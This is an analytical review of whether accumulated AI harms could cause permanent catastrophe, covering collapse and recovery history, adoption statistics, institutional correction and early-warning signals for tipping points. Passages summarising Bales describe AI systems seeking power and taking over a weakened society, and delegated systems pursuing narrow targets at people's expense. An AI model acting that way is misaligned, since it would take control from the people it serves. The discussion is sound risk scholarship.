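*Effects of Response to 2014–2015 Ebola Outbreak on Deaths from Malaria, HIV/AIDS* (Parpia, Ndeffo-Mbah and colleagues, 2016) estimates how many more people would die if treatment for malaria, HIV and tuberculosis fell by half in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Its model gives about 10,600 additional deaths from these diseases, compared with 9,961 reported deaths from Ebola itself. The estimates are very uncertain, with a range for Guinea alone of about 2,600 to 12,400 additional deaths. Halving treatment raised malaria deaths among young children by about half and HIV deaths by only 9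 to 16 percent, so how much one crisis worsens another problem depends on how much the lost capacity matters to that problem. None of the three states collapsed during the epidemic, though they had a great deal of foreign help.

### From collapse to no recovery

The last step in Kasirzadeh's argument, from collapse to irreversible collapse, is the weakest. An October 2026 analysis by Sienicki and Sienicki explains what it would take to establish that step. They define civilisational collapse as a large and persistent loss of the capacities that sustain global civilisation. The loss is permanent only if the conditions for restoring enough of those capacities have gone for good. Two disasters could do the same immediate damage but lead to very different futures if only one spared the knowledge and organisation people would need to rebuild.

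A long-lasting collapse is not necessarily permanent, since a society that has not recovered after 200 years might do so after 300. Anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed. One possible reason is a loss of coordination, because survivors might have the right equipment and experts but no way to organise them. But anyone who gives that reason would also have to explain why no new organisation ever formed.

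Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that such a catastrophe is permanent. If the first were 10 percent and the second 5 percent, the risk of an existential catastrophe by this route would be 0.5 percent. Evidence that AI makes large disasters more likely affects only the first number. They separately count permanent losses that happen without such a disaster.

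Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected. Covid-19, for example, began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This helps explain why a collapse would spread and why there might be no unaffected neighbours to help, but not why the collapse would last. Although millions of people died in the pandemic, the world economy was larger in 2021 than before it began.

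People have also recovered from much worse. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and the population took about two centuries to return to its earlier level. Hiroshima regained its population roughly a decade after the atomic bomb, with help from the rest of Japan.

In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024), Riris, Silva and colleagues used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites to estimate how populations changed in 16 regions across 30,000 years. They found 154 downturns. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 lasted more than 500 years. New downturns often began before a population had regained its former level. Populations that suffered downturns more often were better at withstanding and recovering from them.

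This evidence is encouraging, but all the downturns were regional, and a collapse with no recovery would have left no archaeologists to study it. Jehn (2024) adds that modern civilisation has rarely had to recover from downturns, so it might recover more slowly.

Jehn also roughly estimates that recovery from the lowest possible starting point, hunting and gathering, would take about 5,000 years. Survivors would need about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to build complex states and 500 to industrialise. The last stage is the most doubtful. The Industrial Revolution arguably began independently only once, in Britain, and people have already used up much of the easily reached coal and metal. China moved most of its workforce out of farming in about 50 years, but it could copy countries that had already industrialised.

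Survivors of most collapses would be much better off than hunter-gatherers, because they would have books, tools and cities full of refined metal. A collapse might also remove its own cause, because AI systems need electricity, working networks and replacement chips. The damage would be more likely to continue if the crisis had also started a nuclear war or released an engineered disease. Bales mentions that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to such catastrophes. A second disaster is therefore a more plausible cause of permanent collapse than the accumulated AI harms themselves.

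The Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp is more pessimistic about a modern collapse than about ancient ones. According to the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, Kemp says that people grew taller and healthier after the fall of Rome, and that collapse often freed the subjects of early states from domination and taxes. But a collapse today would be global, and elites trying to hold on to power would have nuclear weapons. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp expects it to be long-lasting, which is a weaker claim than saying it would be permanent.

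The chances of recovery also depend on preparation. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that collapse and recover, and treats the extent and speed of recovery as something people can improve in advance. Preparation can include storing seeds and essential knowledge of farming, medicine and power generation. The seed vault at Svalbard in Norway already holds more than a million samples.

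### A bad order without a collapse

Defenders of the combined-harm argument can reply that a catastrophe could be permanent without a collapse. Bales describes three routes to existential catastrophe, and two of them could leave cities and factories intact.

The first is an extreme concentration of power. A few people, companies or countries get most of the benefits of AI and use surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep their position. Disinformation and exhausted institutions make it harder for anyone to stop them.

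The second is a gradual loss of control as people delegate decisions to AI systems, much as Kulveit and colleagues describe. Bales adds that these systems might serve narrow interests or pursue easily measured targets, such as economic output, at the expense of people's wellbeing.

The third is a takeover by AI systems that seek power. Bales thinks this would be easier in a society already in crisis, because the systems might hold a great deal of power from the start, and people would be too divided to recognise the danger or respond to it. An AI system could therefore succeed with less ability than it would need in a healthy society.

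The first two routes could end in a stable bad order, in which somebody may have both the power and a reason to prevent change. Evidence that societies recover from collapse does not count against these routes, because survivors of a collapse can rebuild if nobody is strong enough to stop them.

The harms that weaken a state could also make it harder for anyone to build a lasting tyranny. Bales suggests that some states might weaken while others grew stronger, or that a weak state might fall to a coup whose leaders then built a strong state. Roughly the latter happened in Russia after 1917, but the Soviet Union lasted only about 70 years. To last longer, a new regime would need some advantage that earlier ones lacked, such as enforcement by machines.

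Bales also counts some fairly comfortable futures as existential catastrophes. If AI systems ran the world tolerably well but prevented people from ever achieving a much better future, humanity would have lost its long-term potential. It is easier to imagine this outcome lasting than a world of ruins, but whether to call it an existential catastrophe, like extinction, is partly a question of values.

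## Whether institutions would correct course in time

Gradual harm would take years to become catastrophic, and people could use those years to stop it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that people mostly would. Critics reply that AI is spreading too quickly for that, or that it will damage the institutions people would need to stop the harm.

### Slow spread and visible damage

Kapoor and Narayanan divide the path from research to social effects into four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using them, and finally organisations, habits and laws adapt. A breakthrough in the first step does not remove the obstacles in the others. Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines to benefit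 from it.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. It cites a review of about 50 uses of software to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical methods that are decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection. The failure gives hospitals a good reason for caution, but some had already adopted a tool that did not work.

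Visible damage can also drive careless companies out of a market. Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and became the leader in driverless cars. Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its driverless-car unit.

Kapoor and Narayanan discuss gradual social harms only briefly, comparing them with the exploitation and inequality of the Industrial Revolution. They think that if AI develops as they expect, these harms are far more important than an AI takeover. They give no separate argument for their view that such harms are unlikely to be existential, so that view has to depend on their general argument that societies will have time to notice damage and recover from it.

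### A race between damage and repair

Whether institutions would correct course in time depends on how fast the damage grows and how fast they respond. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, AI is putting a country's newspapers out of business. Nobody acts until 10 percent of them have closed, and it then takes several years to pass a law that ends the closures. The press can rebuild itself if no more than 30 percent have closed by then. Beyond that point, too few experienced editors are left to train new ones.

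| Newspapers closing each year | Time needed to pass the law | Closed by then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5 years | 25% | The press recovers |
| 5% | 5 years | 35% | The law comes too late |
| 5% | 3 years | 25% | The press recovers |
| 3% | 7 years | 31% | The law comes too late |

In these terms, Kapoor and Narayanan claim that few newspapers would close each year and that people would notice early. They also want governments to invest in resilience, which would let the press survive more closures or recover from them sooner.

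However, institutions that are slow to adopt AI may also be slow to repair the damage it does. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise. They use this example to explain why new technology spreads slowly, but it also shows an institution failing for decades to fix a known problem.

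### How fast AI is spreading

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project who expect much faster progress, argues that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs contracts, meetings and training before it can install a sepsis detector, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking anyone. The forecasters cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

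Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures are weak evidence of how often people use AI or what they use it for. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two surveys presumably counted different things as clinical use.

American figures for 2026 give each side some support. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports a quarterly survey of workers, and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts a government survey of businesses:

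| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Working hours in which people used it | 4.1% (third quarter of 2024) | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Working hours it saved | 1.6% (third quarter of 2024) | 2.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Firms with at least 250 employees that use AI | About 30% (February 2026) | 40.7% (October 2026) |

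AI's share of working hours is still small, but it grew by about half in under two years. It will reach half of all working hours in about 2061 if it keeps gaining the same number of percentage points a year, or in about 2034 if it keeps growing by the same percentage each year. The data so far don't show which is more likely. The AI Futures Project compares this kind of uncertainty to early March 2020, when some people dismissed a Covid pandemic as unproven because most of the world had seen few cases.

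AI use is also broad but shallow. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which draws on the same survey of workers, finds that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3 percent of job tasks are done with AI by most of the people who perform them. Only 17 percent of medical secretaries use AI, compared with the 61 percent predicted from the nature of their work. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors seem to hold some people back, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. But people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, so its use will probably deepen.

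In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, although 69 percent of the firms used it (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*). The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites an even higher figure from the US Census Bureau, with 95.7 percent of businesses reporting that AI had not changed their employment. But only about 18 percent of businesses were using AI at the time, so most had no effect to report. As many as a quarter of those that used it could have hired or cut staff because of it.

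These averages are weak evidence about AI companies, governments and armed forces, which the AI Futures Project thinks matter most. Anthropic, for example, already relies on Claude for most of its code. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

The speed of adoption also matters more for some harms than for others. Institutions become dependent on AI as they hand work to it, so slow adoption gives people time to respond. But posts on Stack Overflow fell sharply within six months of ChatGPT's release, because programmers could change their habits without waiting for their employers.

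### Resilience or restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption gives no protection against criminals, who can misuse AI without reorganising a company. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asks whether AI is a normal technology. In their reply, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan say that Thompson agrees with them about slow economic effects but thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies can release.

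They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before harm has appeared, restricts people who are not responsible for it, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. They doubt that limiting releases would achieve much. Governments could control nuclear weapons partly because these require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would therefore have to ban downloadable models and license the rest, and it would face demands for further powers as AI improved.

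Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to strengthen the systems that criminals attack. When computer worms first spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, built safer browsers and installed fixes faster, and governments did not restrict access to computers. The transition was painful, since for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to cause similar trouble for schools, hospitals and power grids.

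Whether a delay of a few months is worth its drawbacks depends on what people can do in that time. It would hardly help a legislature that needs five years to pass a law, but it could be decisive for a software company that needs six weeks to fix a flaw. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that voluntary tests before a model's release could give defenders more time.

The weakest part of their case is their own account of the American government. They say that accumulated procedures and vetoes have crippled its ability to act, and that its investment in resilience has been underwhelming. Even measures that both sides support, such as requiring AI companies to be more open, had produced no concrete federal action. They are therefore comparing the practical problems of restriction with a resilience programme that the government has largely failed to carry out. They recognise this and conclude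 that policymakers must improve or end up taking harsher and less effective measures later.

### People who fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences doubts the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues because they contain only reinforcing feedback. In these scenarios, people lose their jobs, privacy and influence without organising to stop it.

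People harmed by AI would probably resist, judging by how workers have responded to new technology in the past. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded protection from AI. Jedlička adds that many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers. Countries also differ in their laws and politics, so a harm that goes unopposed in one may provoke strict rules in another.

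The criticism is strong, because a scenario that omits balancing feedback will make almost any harm look unstoppable. But resistance does not always succeed, and Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. Kulveit and colleagues do briefly consider revolt, but assume that security forces equipped with AI would prevent it.

Jedlička does not expect society to correct itself smoothly either. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take control might revolt or force governments to ban it long before it could do so. Jedlička calls such an abrupt social change a "social singularity". The revolt or ban might stop AI development, but governments might also suppress the revolt and strengthen the existing order for decades.

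If Jedlička is right, gradual AI harm could lead to sudden change even if the harm has no threshold, because people's willingness to act would have one. In Granovetter's example of a riot, one more person in the street can bring out many others. Such a reaction would be balancing feedback, but it could also do great damage.

### Music and social media

Music streaming is an example of a quick correction. In October 2026 the service Deezer reported that AI-generated tracks made up more than half of uploads on peak days. Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, and they account for only 1 to 3 percent of what people play.

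The gap between those figures exaggerates Deezer's success, because listeners also choose from decades of older music and most new songs by human musicians find few listeners too. A fairer test would compare Deezer with a similar service that recommends AI tracks. Still, AI uploads have not taken over what people hear. Deezer could also act alone because it controls its own recommendations, whereas signed recordings depend on camera makers and messaging services cooperating.

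Social media is the opposite case, and Kapoor and Narayanan discuss it themselves. They say companies arguably paid too little attention to safety when designing the software that selects posts, competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely more on such software, and regulators were slow to act. After a car crash, investigators can usually find out whether the car was at fault, and if it was, the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Showing that a feed made someone unhappy is much harder. Almost two decades after Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, Kapoor and Narayanan still described the research on such harms as inconclusive.

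A study that Li and colleagues cite helps explain why. It found that some teenagers who used social media more felt better, others felt worse, and many showed little or no difference, so an average could hide any harm.

Many of the gradual harms from AI are like those of social media, which are harder to trace than the harm from a car crash. A patient cannot tell whether a doctor missed a growth because the doctor had lost skill, and nobody can point to an explanation that a programmer never wrote. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that some uses of AI will be like social media, and recommend that governments gather evidence early.

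Researchers have started sooner this time. In one experiment that Li and colleagues describe, three weeks of talking to an overly agreeable chatbot affected how satisfied people were with their real social lives. In another, which lasted four weeks, the assigned type of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to people's wellbeing. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. Neither experiment lasted long enough to detect a harm that takes years to build up.

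### Damage to the institutions that make corrections

All these corrections depend on institutions that can notice a problem and act on it. Kapoor and Narayanan's own list of harms from AI includes the decline of the free press, the erosion of trust and democratic backsliding. If AI weakens newspapers, fewer reporters will investigate the harm it does, and if it weakens elections, politicians will have less reason to respond. In the newspaper example, even if newspapers close at the slower rate, the law comes too late if it takes seven years instead of five. The closures could cause that delay, because voters who read less about them would put less pressure on the legislature.

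The AI Futures Project describes a more direct route, in which AI influences the rules that govern it. It cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. They may be using it to draft memos rather than decide policy, but an official who relied on a model to assess the risks of AI would be less likely to notice a risk that the model had missed. Gradual disempowerment would also leave people who wanted a correction with less power to demand one.

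Damage to institutions can also provoke repair. Readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* became more loyal to the newspaper after they learned how hard it is to recognise fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to encourage such repair by protecting the press and fair labour markets now, since this would be useful however AI develops. In the newspaper example, if the delay were cut from seven years to five, the press could survive a closure rate of 4 percent a year instead of just under 3 percent.

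## Whether a threshold could be detected beforehand

In the newspaper example, a law saves the press only if legislators act well before too many editors have gone. This would be easier if something measurable changed as the limit approached. Near some thresholds, the system does take longer to recover from small shocks. Ecologists and climate scientists have tried for about two decades to use this slower recovery as a warning, with mixed results.

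### Slower recovery

In the equation dx/dt = r + x − x³, the x term pushes x further from its resting point after a small shock, while the −x³ term pulls it back 3x² times as hard. The net pull back is therefore 3x² − 1 for each unit of displacement. It falls from 2 when x rests at −1 to zero at −0.58, where the resting point disappears. As the pull weakens, x takes longer to recover from a shock, which scientists call critical slowing down.

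Real systems receive shocks all the time, so researchers don't have to cause them. When recovery is slow, today's reading still reflects much of yesterday's shock, so successive readings resemble each other more, which statisticians call higher autocorrelation. New shocks also arrive before the old ones have faded, which increases the variance of the readings. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and others proposed that these signals might precede tipping in systems as different as lakes, financial markets and the climate.

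For small random shocks of constant strength, the equation gives these values:

| Pressure r (threshold at 0.385) | Time to undo half of a small shock | Variance, compared with r = 0 | Correlation between readings 0.5 time units apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 0.53 | 1.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.30 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.38 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 0.91 |

Most of the rise in variance happens near the threshold, so by the time it is obvious, the threshold is very close. At r = 0.30, the pressure is 78 percent of the way to the threshold, but the variance has little more than doubled.

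Warning signals have appeared in real systems. Boettiger and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which populations of yeast and cyanobacteria recovered more slowly as researchers pushed them towards collapse. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports a larger experiment, in which researchers added top predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing, but after the change had begun. In all these experiments, the researchers had good reason to expect a threshold before they started, which nobody has for public trust or human skill.

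### Thresholds that give no warning

Critical slowing down is expected when slowly rising pressure causes the tipping. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues point out in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) that theory predicts no such signal when a random shock tips the system or when conditions change too fast for it to keep up. For example, if a single enormous hoax destroyed trust in video, earlier surveys might have looked normal.

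Some slow changes give no warning either. In one model that Boettiger and colleagues describe, a prey population fluctuates less, not more, as predation approaches the level that wipes it out. In other models, a shift that starts in one place spreads across a landscape while most of it is still far from its own threshold.

Whether a threshold can be detected beforehand also depends on how much people differ from one another. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a bundle of fibres under a growing load, where each fibre that breaks shifts its load onto the rest. If the fibres are nearly identical, the first few breaks can destroy the whole bundle without any smaller failures beforehand. If their strengths vary moderately, the bursts of breakage get larger as collapse approaches, and an observer could notice them. Granovetter's model of a riot has the same structure.

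The professional investigators in the model of faked recordings behave like the nearly identical fibres. Their feedback gain stays at zero until the first one quits, then jumps past 1. Critical slowing down requires a gain that climbs gradually towards 1, so a researcher who tracked the number of investigators still working would see nothing unusual until the collapse began.

Slowing can also occur without a threshold. Boettiger and colleagues describe a grazing model in which variance and autocorrelation both rise even though the population declines smoothly. An alarm based on these two measures would falsely predict a collapse.

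### Watching the wrong variable

Even when a system does slow down, researchers may miss the signal if what they measure only partly reflects the slowdown. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, September 2026) treats each reading as a mixture of the part of the system that is about to tip and other parts that fluctuate harmlessly. The first part's contribution grows as the system nears the threshold, but the other parts can mask it.

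Their formula gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose a pressure rises steadily for 20 years until it reaches a threshold, and researchers raise the alarm once variance is 50 percent above its starting level. If the readings reflect only the endangered part, the alarm comes about nine years before the threshold. If that part supplies half of the initial variance, the alarm comes five years before, and if it supplies a tenth, about seven months before.

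Surveys of trust in news could fail to show a warning signal, because belief in genuine recordings may account for little of the variation in their results. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal does not show that a system is far from tipping.

Connections between systems can also shorten the warning time. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) modelled a slow system whose tipping sets off a faster one. The slow system may give ample warning before it tips, but the faster one gives warning only once the slow one is already tipping. If a profession gradually lost its expertise and the hospitals that relied on it then failed quickly, the hospitals' statistics might look normal until the expertise was already collapsing.

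### Missed collapses and false alarms

For years, researchers mostly tested warning signals on systems they knew had tipped, which reveals little about how often the signals give false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured the rates of both false alarms and missed transitions. They used a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas that experimenters drove to a crash, and an Antarctic ice-core record of the approach to an ice age.

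They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system nearing a fold. They then generated 500 artificial records from each model and checked how well a rising trend in variance separated the two groups. They also tested a more demanding method that compares how well the two models fit a record. The false alarm rate here is the share of stable systems that set off the alarm.

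| Record | Method | Collapses caught if 5% of stable systems set off the alarm | False alarm rate if the method catches 90% of collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population, 40 readings | Rising variance | 25% | 49% |
| | Model comparison | 61% | 55% |
| Water fleas, 16 readings | Rising variance | 5% | 81% |
| | Model comparison | 34% | 35% |
| Ice core, 121 readings | Rising variance | 5.4% | 93% |
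| | Model comparison | 100% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, rising variance did hardly better than a random alarm. Model comparison did much better for the ice core, but the test favored it because the artificial records came from the same two models that it compares. Boettiger and Hastings call their test a best case for both methods, since every endangered system in it was approaching a fold. A social scientist would not know whether an endangered system was approaching a fold.

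Historical examples can make the signals look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population under constant conditions, so that it could collapse only by chance. They picked out 266 runs that had collapsed. These runs showed rising variance and autocorrelation more often than the others, although nothing had pushed them towards a threshold. To collapse by chance, a population must suffer many losses within a short time, which makes successive readings more alike, raising autocorrelation, and spreads the readings over a wider range, raising variance.

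Anyone who studied only famous collapses of public trust could make the same mistake. They could avoid it by also studying societies where trust did not collapse under similar pressure, or by running experiments with controls, as the lake researchers did.

### Ten beehives

The November 2026 study by Proverbio and colleagues directly compared collapses with survivals, using 2018 records from ten beehives in northern Italy. Five were infested with a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes.

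Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy hives. The researchers scored each indicator by how often it ranked a hive that collapsed as more endangered than a healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5. Variance scored 0.32 on daily averages and 0.53 on the full data, and autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. Average temperature, which doesn't rely on tipping-point theory, scored 0.57 and 0.66. With only ten hives, these scores are imprecise, but they give no reason to prefer variance or autocorrelation to average temperature.

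Simulations suggest better sensors would not have solved the problem. In a simulated colony, one year of data produced no lasting signal, even with ten readings a day. Variance and autocorrelation became reliable signals only after about 1,600 days, but mites can destroy a colony within one or two years. Temperature was also a poor measure of a colony's strength, because some hives stayed warm while losing bees.

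### What an alarm is worth

Even a fairly sensitive alarm is usually wrong when the danger is rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 systems are near a threshold, and that an alarm catches 90 percent of those but also goes off for 50 percent of the stable ones, roughly the false alarm rate for variance in the simulated population. On average, it will go off for 4.5 systems near a threshold and 47.5 stable ones, so only about 9 percent of its alarms will be correct. If just one system in 100 were near a threshold, fewer than 2 percent would be correct.

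A stricter alarm that goes off for 5 percent of stable systems raises the share of true alarms to 21 percent, but it catches only 25 percent of endangered systems.

A 9 percent chance of collapse can still justify action if the response is cheap. Suppose a collapse would cost $15 billion and a government could prevent it for $1 billion. Prevention is worthwhile if the chance of collapse exceeds about 7 percent, so an alarm that raises the estimated chance from 5 to 9 percent would justify it. If prevention cost $5 billion, the chance would have to exceed 33 percent, and the alarm would not change the decision. Weak alarms are therefore better suited to starting an investigation than to justifying a ban.

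The calculation can't be done for AI because nobody knows what share of institutions are near a threshold. It could be 5 in 100, none, or most of them.

### What researchers could measure for AI

Four quantities would be worth tracking. For each, some related data already exist, mostly from studies with other aims:

| Quantity | Examples of existing data | Length of the record | What it could show |
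|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of trust after an exposed fake | Experiments on belief in genuine clips after a warning about fakes | Usually minutes | Distance to a threshold, if one exists |
| Performance with AI switched off | Tests of small groups of doctors and pilots | One test or one withdrawal of AI | Distance to a minimum standard of service |
| Overlap of models' errors | Comparisons of up to 349 language models | Snapshots | The size of a possible shared failure |
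| Diversity of users' views | Topics of conversations with ChatGPT | One year | A trend |

The recovery of trust after an exposed fake fits the theory most closely. If a panel judged new genuine clips every few days, the results would show how long belief takes to return to normal after each famous hoax. Ashwin and colleagues explain that when pressure on a system rises steadily, the square of its recovery rate falls in a straight line as the system nears a fold, so researchers can extend the line to estimate when it will reach zero.

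For example, suppose that extra doubt takes 10 days to halve in the first year, then 11.5, 14 and 20 days in the next three. The square of the recovery rate falls each year by a quarter of its original value, so it would reach zero in the fifth year if the trend continued. Ashwin and colleagues warn that even a very good fit does not guarantee that a trend will continue. If the pressure levelled off in the fourth year, the system would never tip.

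Drills with AI switched off would directly measure how well an institution can still work without it. A hospital could stop its AI for a day each year, with safeguards for patients, and count how many scans its staff read correctly. If they read 100, 90 and 80 in successive years, and the hospital needed at least 60 to keep its emergency department open, it would have about two years left at that rate. This threshold is a minimum standard and not necessarily a tipping point. To learn whether losing skill leads to further loss, the hospital would need to run longer drills and record how quickly skill returned with practice, and whether staff who had lost more skill handed more work back to the AI afterwards.

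Errors that models share are the easiest of the four to track. Researchers could build a record covering several years by asking each new model, and any older ones still available, the same questions. If they also knew which institutions used which models, the record would show how large a shock institutions should prepare for. But greater overlap would not mean that a tipping point was near, because shared errors make large failures more likely even without feedback.

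A fall in the diversity of people's views is harder to interpret. The WildChat conversations show some declines around model updates, but these need not mean lock-in. It would be more informative to correct a model's false answer and time how long the false belief survives among users and in later models' answers. In the equations for lock-in, recycled errors fade more slowly the closer the gain is to 1, so if corrected errors took longer to disappear from one year to the next, that would suggest the gain was rising.

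Short records are a serious limitation. An annual survey that began when ChatGPT was released in late 2022 would have only about five readings so far, and with the water fleas, 16 were too few for rising variance to be useful. Weekly readings would help, but the simulated bees show that frequent measurement cannot fully replace a long record. AI also changes fast, whereas Ashwin and colleagues list slow pressure as a condition for a skilful warning. A panel might need a year to establish a normal recovery time, and by then people could be looking at fakes of a different quality.

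### An attempt to monitor trust in science

Sobkowicz (2026) shows in *Below the Surface* how much work such monitoring requires. Science looks healthy by the usual counts of papers and researchers, but Sobkowicz argues that damage could be slowly accumulating and might end in a sudden collapse of science as a social institution. The proposed model tracks four quantities: how often researchers make breakthroughs, how much of their output checks earlier work, how much the public trusts them, and how attractive a research career is.

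Sobkowicz borrows part of the mathematics from the study of metal fatigue. If a bridge has lost a fraction ω of its sound material, the stress on the rest is multiplied by 1/(1 − ω). The added stress causes further damage, which is a reinforcing feedback. When damage to one quantity makes the others more vulnerable, the surviving fractions multiply. If each of the four quantities fell by 20 percent, the remaining capacity would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, and the strain of ordinary pressures on science would be almost two and a half times as great. The model also allows for opponents who deliberately attack the weakest part.

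Sobkowicz then lists observable signs of damage and grades the evidence for each. Surveys can measure public trust directly and with little delay. Replication failures and retractions take much longer to appear. Sobkowicz estimates that the loss of institutional memory is irreversible, but researchers can infer it only from models and case studies, after a very long lag. If this pattern holds for AI, the most permanent damage may be the hardest to detect in time.

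The paper proposes a plan for research and does not yet provide a warning system. Its equations have not been fitted to data, and the repair times are Sobkowicz's own estimates. Sobkowicz says that validated early warning indicators for science do not exist and that the data cannot show whether a tipping point is near. Averages may also mislead, because overall trust in scientists can stay high while some groups refuse certain vaccines. A survey of average trust in video could similarly miss a community that had stopped believing any video.

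### Agreeing on the danger but not on where it begins

Detecting a threshold would matter even if everyone agreed that it existed and that crossing it would be terrible. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) shows why through an experiment with groups of ten people. Each person could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

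Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips. Others knew only a range, with every number in it equally likely. Players could discuss a target and make pledges, but nobody had to keep them. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, report the results, which fit a simple calculation of what one more chip is worth to its buyer:

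| Chips needed | Approximate value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the 150th | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None |

When the group needs exactly 150 chips and has 149, the last chip saves its buyer €15. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only about 1 percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment, so a selfish player would not spend €1 on the chip. The ten players together gain €2 from it, so the group loses when nobody buys it. Buying becomes worthwhile for a selfish player only when the range is narrower than about 16 chips, and the players' success also changed at around that width.

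*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) found that groups still cooperated when they were uncertain only about how bad the disaster would be. Better evidence of where the threshold lies might therefore do more for cooperation than better evidence that an AI catastrophe would be terrible.

A warning that arrives partway through is less effective. Hurlstone and colleagues had 40 groups of six play a ten-round game. Some groups began knowing only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, and before the sixth round some of these received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 did not have this effect. Existing indicators of AI harms are far less precise than even the wider warning.

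Hurlstone and colleagues cite research in which people contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when there was no threshold and damage grew with each missing contribution. Warnings about tipping points in AI harm may therefore encourage some restraint even if nobody can locate the tipping points, but these experiments suggest that the restraint would be less than is needed.

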